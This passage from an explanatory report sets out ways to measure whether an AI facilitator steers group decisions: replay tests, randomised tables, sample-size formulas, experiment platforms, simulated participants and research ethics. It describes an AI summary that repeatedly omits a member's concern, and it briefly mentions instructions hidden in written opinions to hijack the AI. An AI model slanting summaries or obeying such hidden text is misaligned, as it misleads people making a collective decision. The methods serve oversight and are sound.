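If the organisers also seat people at random, they can estimate human influence. By chance, some tables will begin with three supporters of plan A and others with two. Suppose that, with the first facilitator, 70% of the three-supporter tables and 35% of the two-supporter tables choose plan A, while with the second facilitator 60% and 55% do. Replacing one opponent with a supporter then raises the chance of choosing plan A by 35 percentage points with the first facilitator and 5 with the second. These estimates include the effects of people's other traits as well as their opinions, because supporters of plan A may also be more talkative.

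The fourth step is the replay test, which works best on the AI's early messages, before members have had much chance to react to it. Reruns can also reveal instructions to the AI that someone has hidden in a written opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies this type of attack in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

The last vote should take place before the tables report to the whole assembly. Once the tables have heard from each other, a facilitator at one table can affect people at all the others, and the comparison between versions is no longer valid.

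### The committee of five

A committee of five is too small to divide into tables, so suppose it carries out every step except the third. The first private vote is 3–2 for plan B, and the last is 4–1 for plan A. Comparing the ballots shows that Ana and Ben switched. In the log, the AI's summary lists the savings from plan A but omits Carla's worry about maintenance. When the testers rerun the AI on the same discussion, it omits her worry in 17 of 20 summaries, while another model omits it in 4 of 20.

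The committee now knows that the omission was typical of this AI and that a different one would probably have mentioned the problem. It doesn't know whether mentioning it would have changed the result. Asking Ana and Ben would help a little, but people often don't notice what influenced them.

Outsiders can provide a rough estimate. Suppose the testers recruit 400 people who initially prefer plan B and have them read the discussion, half with the original summary and half with one that includes Carla's worry. With the original summary, 45% switch to plan A, compared with 25% with the fuller one. If everyone who would switch after reading the fuller summary would also switch after reading the original, then 44% of those who switched with the original (20 of every 45) would have stayed with plan B if they had read the fuller one.

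If Ana and Ben are like these readers and would have reacted independently, the chance that both would have stayed with plan B is 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20%. If the other three would still have voted as they did, this is also the chance that the fuller summary would have reversed the decision. The estimate is less reliable the more Ana and Ben differ from the readers, who are strangers and will never have to live with either plan.

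An organisation with many committees can measure influence better by randomly assigning facilitators to committees or agenda items. It would then learn the average effect of its facilitators, but not who made the difference in this 4–1 vote.

### How many groups are enough?

Small effects require a large number of groups. For the larger charity experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* gives the formula

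number of groups = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strict the test for chance results is, and *z*₂ depends on how likely the experiment should be to detect a real effect.

The researchers compared two facilitators with no facilitator. To allow for making two comparisons, they divided the usual 5% limit on false alarms by two, which gives *z*₁ = 2.241. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so *z*₂ = 0.842. For an effect of 0.19 standard deviations,

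(2.241 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.19² = 263.3

which rounds up to 264 groups. The researchers recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups of three, but excluded every group that lost a member, and only 225 groups finished. That lowered the chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 from 80% to about 73%.

An assembly would need far more groups, because each group in the charity experiment worked under all three conditions and could be compared with itself. A table that discusses plans A and B once provides only one result. With a single comparison between two separate sets of tables, *z*₁ falls to 1.96, but the number of tables for each version is

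2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*²

To detect a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between tables, the organisers would need 435 tables for each version. That is 870 tables and 4,350 people in total, the equivalent of 44 assemblies.

An assembly with ten tables for each version has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.25 standard deviations. If average support for plan A has a standard deviation of 10 points across tables, the facilitator would have to shift it by about 12.5 points. A shift of 5 points could easily decide a close vote, but the organisers would detect it only about one time in five. Counting the 100 members separately would not solve this, because people at the same table hear the same facilitator and each other.

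If one assembly finds no clear difference between facilitators, that is almost no evidence that the facilitators are harmless. Assemblies could learn much more by using the same protocol and pooling their results. An assembly that discusses nine questions could also reassign the facilitators for each one. If the nine results were independent, the assembly could then detect an average effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, but they probably would not be entirely independent.

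A real group decides only once, but testers can easily rerun an AI facilitator hundreds of times. Even with a single assembly, they can therefore measure precisely how much the AI's messages depend on what members said. This is usually the strongest evidence available for a single decision.

### Platforms for running the missing comparison

Organisers who cannot experiment on their own assembly can test its facilitator on other people first. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform for such experiments. The charity researchers used this platform, which lets people without programming skills combine private surveys, group chats and votes, and add an AI mediator to any stage. It can also group people by their survey answers, for example to mix supporters and opponents of a plan. In its first year of public use, 88 account holders created 597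 experiments, with 9,195 participant entries.

The platform records the calls to the AI and exports the chats, votes and settings together, which provides most of the data needed for a replay test. Experimenters can change the AI's instructions during a discussion, which is useful in a pilot but would spoil a comparison between facilitators. The public version deletes experiment data after six months, so anyone who may need to investigate a decision later will need to have saved a copy.

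The platform's settings can affect human influence. In early versions, fast models answered before people could and dominated the discussion, so the designers added a typing delay, measured in words per minute. Two experiments with the same AI and instructions could therefore give people different opportunities to speak if their typing delays differ.

Alsobay and colleagues have released the software behind their city experiment as the Group-AI Interaction Laboratory (GRAIL), which is also open source. It suits hidden profile tasks well because each participant sees a private briefing beside the group chat and cannot copy and paste from it. That prevents people from sharing every fact at once or giving the briefing to another AI. In the city experiment, participants reported their group's choice and how much they agreed with it, but did not vote privately before the discussion. Anyone following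 the five steps would need to add that vote.

### Simulated participants

Recruiting hundreds of groups is expensive, so researchers could instead have AIs play the members and repeat the discussion with a different facilitator. The simulation would have to predict how Ana would vote after a conversation she never had. Some evidence suggests that AIs can predict people's opinions, but that is easier than predicting how someone would vote after a different conversation.

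Gudiño-Rosero's thesis includes a test based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models predicted more accurately than a simple rule which assumed that left-wing and right-wing voters always prefer their own candidate's policies. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

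The models in that test included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so current ones may well be more accurate. But the test was about stable preferences, and nobody in it changed their mind after hearing an argument. It also used AI predictions to supplement answers from real people, which is much safer than replacing them.

Qian and colleagues recommend simulated participants for cheap trial runs, but they describe simulations made up entirely of AIs as "detached from human behavior", which is a judgement about the field and not a measurement. The *Habermolt* platform provides more direct evidence. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on interviews about the topic. If simulated members are too similar, they may agree too easily and make a facilitator look more effective than it is. A simulation could also hide steering if the same model plays the facilitator and the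 members, because they may share tendencies.

Organisers can test a simulation against real discussions, but a high score can be misleading. Suppose 80 of the assembly's 100 members never change sides. A simulation that predicts nobody will change is right about 80% of members, but it is useless for measuring a facilitator's influence. A better test is whether simulated groups show the same difference between two facilitators as real groups in a randomised experiment. Until a simulation has passed that test on similar decisions, it can help organisers choose which facilitators to try with real groups, but it cannot show what an assembly would have decided.

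### Is it ethical to experiment on real decisions?

Randomly withholding an AI's advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps. In Dane County, the judge never received information that the researchers knew to be wrong, and Harvard's ethics board approved the trial. But if the advice does help, withholding it causes harm. If Grimon and Mills's estimate is right, the roughly 2,300 children in their control group had about 80 more injury admissions than they would have had if the teams had seen their scores. Without their trial, however, nobody would have had good evidence that the scores helped. When it ended, the county where it took place made the scores available for all children.

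Planting an error in a real decision would show an institution how often its staff catch mistakes, which randomly withholding advice cannot do. But it is harder to defend, because the researchers know that the advice is wrong. If a board refuses someone a grant because of a planted error, the applicant is harmed by a test they never agreed to. Consent from the decision-makers is not enough. Participants in the charity experiment agreed to take part and knew when an AI was present, but the charities stood to lose money if a facilitator shifted the allocations.

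One compromise is to plant an error during a real meeting and correct it before the binding vote. For example, the committee's AI could understate the maintenance cost of plan A, and the chair could reveal the true figure if nobody noticed. This limits the harm but does not remove it, because the false figure may already have shaped the discussion, and members may trust the next summary less even if it is accurate. Warning members in advance that some summaries contain errors is more honest, but it makes them more careful, so they will catch more errors than they normally would.

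Practice cases avoid these problems if members cannot tell them from real ones and someone removes them before any decision takes effect. A grants board that handles hundreds of applications can do this easily. A citizens' assembly that meets once cannot hide a practice question among its real ones, so its organisers would have to test the facilitator on other people beforehand.
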